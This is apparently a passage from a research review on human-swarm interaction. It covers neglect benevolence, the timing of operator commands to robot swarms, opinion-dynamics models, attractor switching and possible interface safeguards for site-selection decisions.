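In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) developed the concept of neglect benevolence for a different kind of task. An operator guided 40 simulated wheeled robots around a 100 by 100 metre area to find 40 coloured targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use.

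The operator mainly gave the swarm a direction to move in. Each robot misread the direction by a random amount, then corrected its heading by averaging it with its neighbours' headings every two seconds. After a while, robots that could sense one another moved the same way. When the operator gave a new direction, the errors returned and the averaging had to start again. The operator could also apply constraints that pushed robots apart if they were too close and pulled them together if they were too far apart. Applying these constraints too soon disturbed the averaging.

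Human-robot researchers already used "neglect tolerance" for how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops. That idea assumes a neglected robot gets steadily worse. A swarm that is still settling may get better when left alone, so Walker and colleagues chose the word "benevolence" for neglect that helps.

Each of 21 participants did the task under three conditions, in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and information about its state took 10 seconds to come back. The third had the same delays, but the display showed where each robot would probably be 20 seconds ahead.

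| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Direction commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

(Connectivity measures how closely linked the robots are, and is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups.)

Operators whose feedback was delayed gave fewer commands, and their swarms stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues regard this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The result is better evidence that frequent commands disrupt a swarm than that operators should wait, because operators found the most targets without a delay, even though they gave the most commands and their swarms were the least connected. The delay also left operators with old information, which could have hidden a benefit from waiting. Nobody was told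 to wait, so the experiment could not separate the effect of waiting from the effect of old information.

The results also depended on what operators were waiting for. Those who seldom applied the constraints let the robots reach agreement on 74 per cent of their direction commands, but covered less ground. Those who often applied them covered more ground, but made larger errors in direction. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

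### The best moment for an input

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. Suppose that a swarm is moving towards one goal when the operator decides on another. Let $J(t)$ be the cost if the operator gives the new goal at time $t$, such as the total time until the swarm reaches it. The swarm shows neglect benevolence if

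$$J(t) < J(0) \quad \text{for some } t > 0,$$

and the best input time is the one that makes $J$ smallest. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that this happens in a class of linear systems, whose rate of change is proportional to their state, and worked out an algorithm for the best time.

A single robot can show why waiting can help. Suppose its speed, in units per second, is always a tenth of its remaining distance, so it slows down as it approaches its goal. It starts at 0 and is heading for 10 when the operator wants it at 5. If the operator changes the goal at once, the robot slows down early and takes about 39 seconds to come within 0.1 of the new goal. If the operator waits, the robot is still moving fast when it reaches 5 after about 7 seconds, and changing the goal then stops it there. If the new goal were at −5 instead, the robot would move farther from it every second the operator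 waited, so it would be best to change the goal at once. In a swarm, waiting helps some robots and hurts others, so the best moment is a compromise that depends on each robot's position.

People cannot be expected to do this calculation in their heads. Nagavalli and colleagues suggested automated aids for it, then tested how well people manage without one. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), operators had to change a swarm's shape at the right moment. The operators learned to come close to the best timing, and they did better with displays that made it easy to see how far the robots agreed. Thome (2014), in a student poster also called *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated neglect benevolence with several small wheeled robots called TurtleBots.

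Other evidence on learning is more mixed. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, concluded that people adapt with practice but cannot know immediately when to act unless the display helps them. Kolling reports signs of learned waiting among trained and expert operators who guided robots using only local sensor information. Some of them saw the whole swarm in the first of three trials, but they did not learn faster. He leaves the question of when people can learn the right timing to future work.

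According to a thesis abstract from Carnegie Mellon University, an adversary can shift the point on which a whole swarm agrees by changing only when some robots update their state. Late messages may therefore bias the result in any swarm, even if every message is true.

### From moving formations to choices among sites

The advice to let a swarm settle only partly applies to a swarm choosing a site. In the shape-changing task, settling removes disturbances, and the operator can usually still give a new goal afterwards. A swarm choosing a site settles by becoming more committed, and after lock-in the available commands have no effect until the next decision. In the formal definition, the cost of waiting would jump at lock-in instead of rising gradually.

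The benefit of waiting also differs. Operators in the formation studies already knew the new goal and only had to decide when to send the command, whereas an operator supervising a best-of-n decision waits mainly to find out which goal is right.

The risk of sending a command before the previous one has taken effect does carry over. An abandon command can take about a minute to reach all of a site's supporters, and agents sent out by an investigate command recruit nobody until they return. An operator who sees no change after 15 seconds and repeats the command is reacting to a state that does not yet reflect the first one. A reasonable rule is to wait at least one round trip before judging a command, unless commitment is imminent.

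Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, suggest that neglect benevolence may hold for swarms in general. They also describe a trade-off between how many agents an operator influences and how long the influence has to last. An operator who reaches every agent can change the group quickly, while one who reaches only a few has to persist for a long time and may still fail. They expect this trade-off to apply to nest selection, though their evidence comes from flocks and rings. If it does, an operator who reaches few agents has to start earlier than one who reaches many.

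### Why a small input sometimes goes a long way

A group that has not yet settled on an option can be very easy to influence, and the same group can be almost immovable later. Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2023) analysed this in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, a mathematical study of how groups form opinions. They found that a group responds most strongly to small inputs when it is close to the tipping point between staying undecided and forming an opinion. A simplified version of their model, with one variable for the whole group, is

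$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u\tanh(x) + b.$$

Here $x$ is the group's leaning, positive for one option and negative for the other. The parameter $u$ is the members' level of attention to one another, and $b$ is the operator's input. Without input, the group drifts back to neutral if $u$ is below 1 and settles on an option if $u$ is above 1.

| Attention $u$ | The group without input | Effect of an input |
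|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays neutral | An input of 0.01 moves its leaning to 0.02 |
| 1.0 | Is at the tipping point | An input of 0.01 moves its leaning to about 0.3 |
| 2.0 | Settles at a leaning of 1.9 or −1.9 | Reversing the leaning takes an opposing input of more than 0.53 |

The same input has about fifteen times as much effect at the tipping point as in the group that pays little attention. Once the group has settled, an opposing input has to be more than fifty times as large to reverse the choice. Sensitivity near the tipping point can be a disadvantage, because a false report or a hasty command also has its greatest effect there.

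The drones follow the same rules throughout a decision, so they do not approach their tipping point gradually. In the bee equations, one site's lead over an equally good site grows at the rate $\rho x_u - \alpha$, which is highest when every agent is uncommitted. By that reasoning, a drone swarm is easiest to influence at the start, when the operator knows least. Reina and colleagues proposed, for other reasons, that a swarm begin with little signalling and increase it later. Such a swarm could be easiest to influence after it had explored the area.

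### Pushing a swarm out of a stable state

In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich simulate what happens after a swarm has settled. An attractor is a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance. Their 100 simulated agents had two attractors, the flock and the rotating ring described earlier. The researchers propose that an operator should supervise a swarm by choosing between attractors, without managing individual agents.

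The swarm's state depended partly on its history, an effect engineers call hysteresis. When Brown and colleagues gradually enlarged the distance within which agents matched their neighbours' headings, the ring turned into a flock. When they reduced the distance again, the flock remained a flock until the distance reached zero. If the same is true of a site decision, a setting that would have kept the swarm from choosing a poor site may not reverse the choice once the swarm has made it.

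To find out how much influence it takes to switch states, the researchers had a simulated operator guide between 10 and 100 of the agents towards a point for 200 seconds. They then removed the influence and waited 50 seconds to see whether the new state lasted. What they saw during the intervention was often a poor guide to the result:

- When the operator pulled the agents of a ring towards a distant point, the ring became a flock, but the guided agents drew ahead and stretched it out. Without the influence, it usually turned back into a ring.
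- When the operator steered the headings of agents in a flock to make them form a ring, the guided agents often circled in opposite directions and the ring could not form. It formed after the operator stopped. Brown and colleagues give this as an example of neglect benevolence.

An operator can therefore stop too soon or continue too long, and the screen may lead them to do the opposite of what is needed. When a swarm is choosing a site, the equivalent check is whether support for a site keeps growing after the operator stops sending commands.

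Under a quorum rule, some agents ignored the operator but followed guided neighbours once they sensed more than a set number of them. With the most sensitive threshold, the number of guided agents needed to switch the swarm stayed roughly constant as the swarm grew from 100 to 400 agents, whereas it rose rapidly without the rule. Raising the threshold made switches less likely, which protects the swarm from faulty or hostile agents but makes it harder for an operator to rescue the swarm. The researchers suggest choosing the threshold before a mission.

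The study had no human participants, and its flock was not choosing the better of two options when it became a ring. A steady push can also reverse the flock's switch between attractors, but it cannot reverse the drones' commitment.

### Safeguards against bad timing

Designers can make it harder for operators to step in at the wrong time, or limit the consequences when they do. The four safeguards below differ in which error they address and how much they have been tested.

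| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a decisive command below a level of support | Too early | The drone studies used a 30 per cent limit, but did not compare it with any other limit or with none |
| Influence that expires | Too early, and forgotten commands | Ashcraft and colleagues used beacons that lasted about seven seconds, and did not vary the duration |
| A command to slow or hold deliberation | Too late | None from user studies |
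| An alert before quorum | Too late | Operators reacted about equally fast with and without an outline at 30 per cent |

The refusal rule measures a site's popularity, which the operator's own investigate commands can create. A rule based on evidence would address hasty decisions more directly. For example, the interface could ask for confirmation until agents had made at least eight visits to each of the two highest-valued sites. A warning would be better than a refusal, since the operator may have information that the robots cannot sense. The same rule would also work for the abandon command.

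Expiry limits the damage from a command the operator has forgotten, but not from one the operator keeps repeating. In the study by Ashcraft and colleagues, people with high influence placed about 19.5 beacons a minute. Each beacon lasted about seven seconds, so on average they had more than two active at once. This constant use of beacons was one reason some swarms never decided.

Runs with simulated operators suggest that changing targets also prevents decisions. With high influence, 10 of 90 runs ended undecided when the operator stuck to one site, compared with 25 when it updated its target from the robots' reports. The limiter described earlier cut the 25 to 4, but it did not help human operators in the same way.

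A hold command would slow the growth of the lead. In the illustration at the start, halving the growth rate from 0.8 to 0.4 per minute would leave a lead of 20 after four minutes instead of 98. Agents could continue to explore and assess sites while they recruited less, so the operator would gain information with less growth in the lead. Abandonment would also keep reducing support for poor sites.

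The hold would have to start before the first agents commit, and it would also slow swarms that were heading for the right site. The closest existing proposal is Crandall and colleagues' rate control. The bias-reducing model supports the hold only indirectly, because its greater accuracy may come from its correction for distance and not from the extra time.

An alert is useful only if it leaves time to act. Operators in the drone studies took about 40 seconds to send a decide command after a site passed 30 per cent support, and an abandon command needs up to a minute to take full effect. An alert would therefore have to come about 100 seconds before commitment. On a hard decision, a swarm using the original model alone would be about halfway through by then. A swarm using the bias-reducing model, which took 5.8 minutes on hard decisions, would be about two thirds of the way through, and the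 alert could draw on much better evidence.

Alerting the operator before every quorum would also produce many unnecessary warnings, because unaided swarms using the bias-reducing model chose the best site in about three quarters of decisions. Alerting only when the leading site was not the highest-valued one would be more selective. Neither the 30 per cent outline nor the 50 per cent line on the progress bars shows whether the leading site is the highest-valued one.

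### The experiment that is missing

No study of best-of-n decisions appears to have experimentally varied when operators intervene. The drone studies let operators act whenever they wished, and Ashcraft and colleagues varied influence and information, not timing. One of their simulated operators placed beacons slightly less often after about seven minutes, but they did not test that operator without this change.

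Grosh and Goodrich came closest to testing when operators should step in, using simulated operators and message delays that determined how late orders could arrive. Those delays affected coordination among several operators, so the result does not show when one operator should redirect one swarm.

The intervention counts from the drone studies cannot fill the gap. Operators probably stepped in sooner when the right choice was obvious, so a simple comparison of early and late interventions would mix the effect of timing with the effect of difficulty.

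Researchers could test the effect of timing directly by saving the state of a simulated swarm at several points in the same decision, for example when the leading site reached 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent support, and continuing the simulation from each point with and without the same command. With a scripted operator, they could run thousands of these cases in little computing time and measure how quickly the benefit of a command declines. Trials with people would have to be larger than the existing ones. Reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent would take about 290 decisions in each condition, or about 25 operators making twelve decisions each, and more if each operator's decisions tend to be similar.
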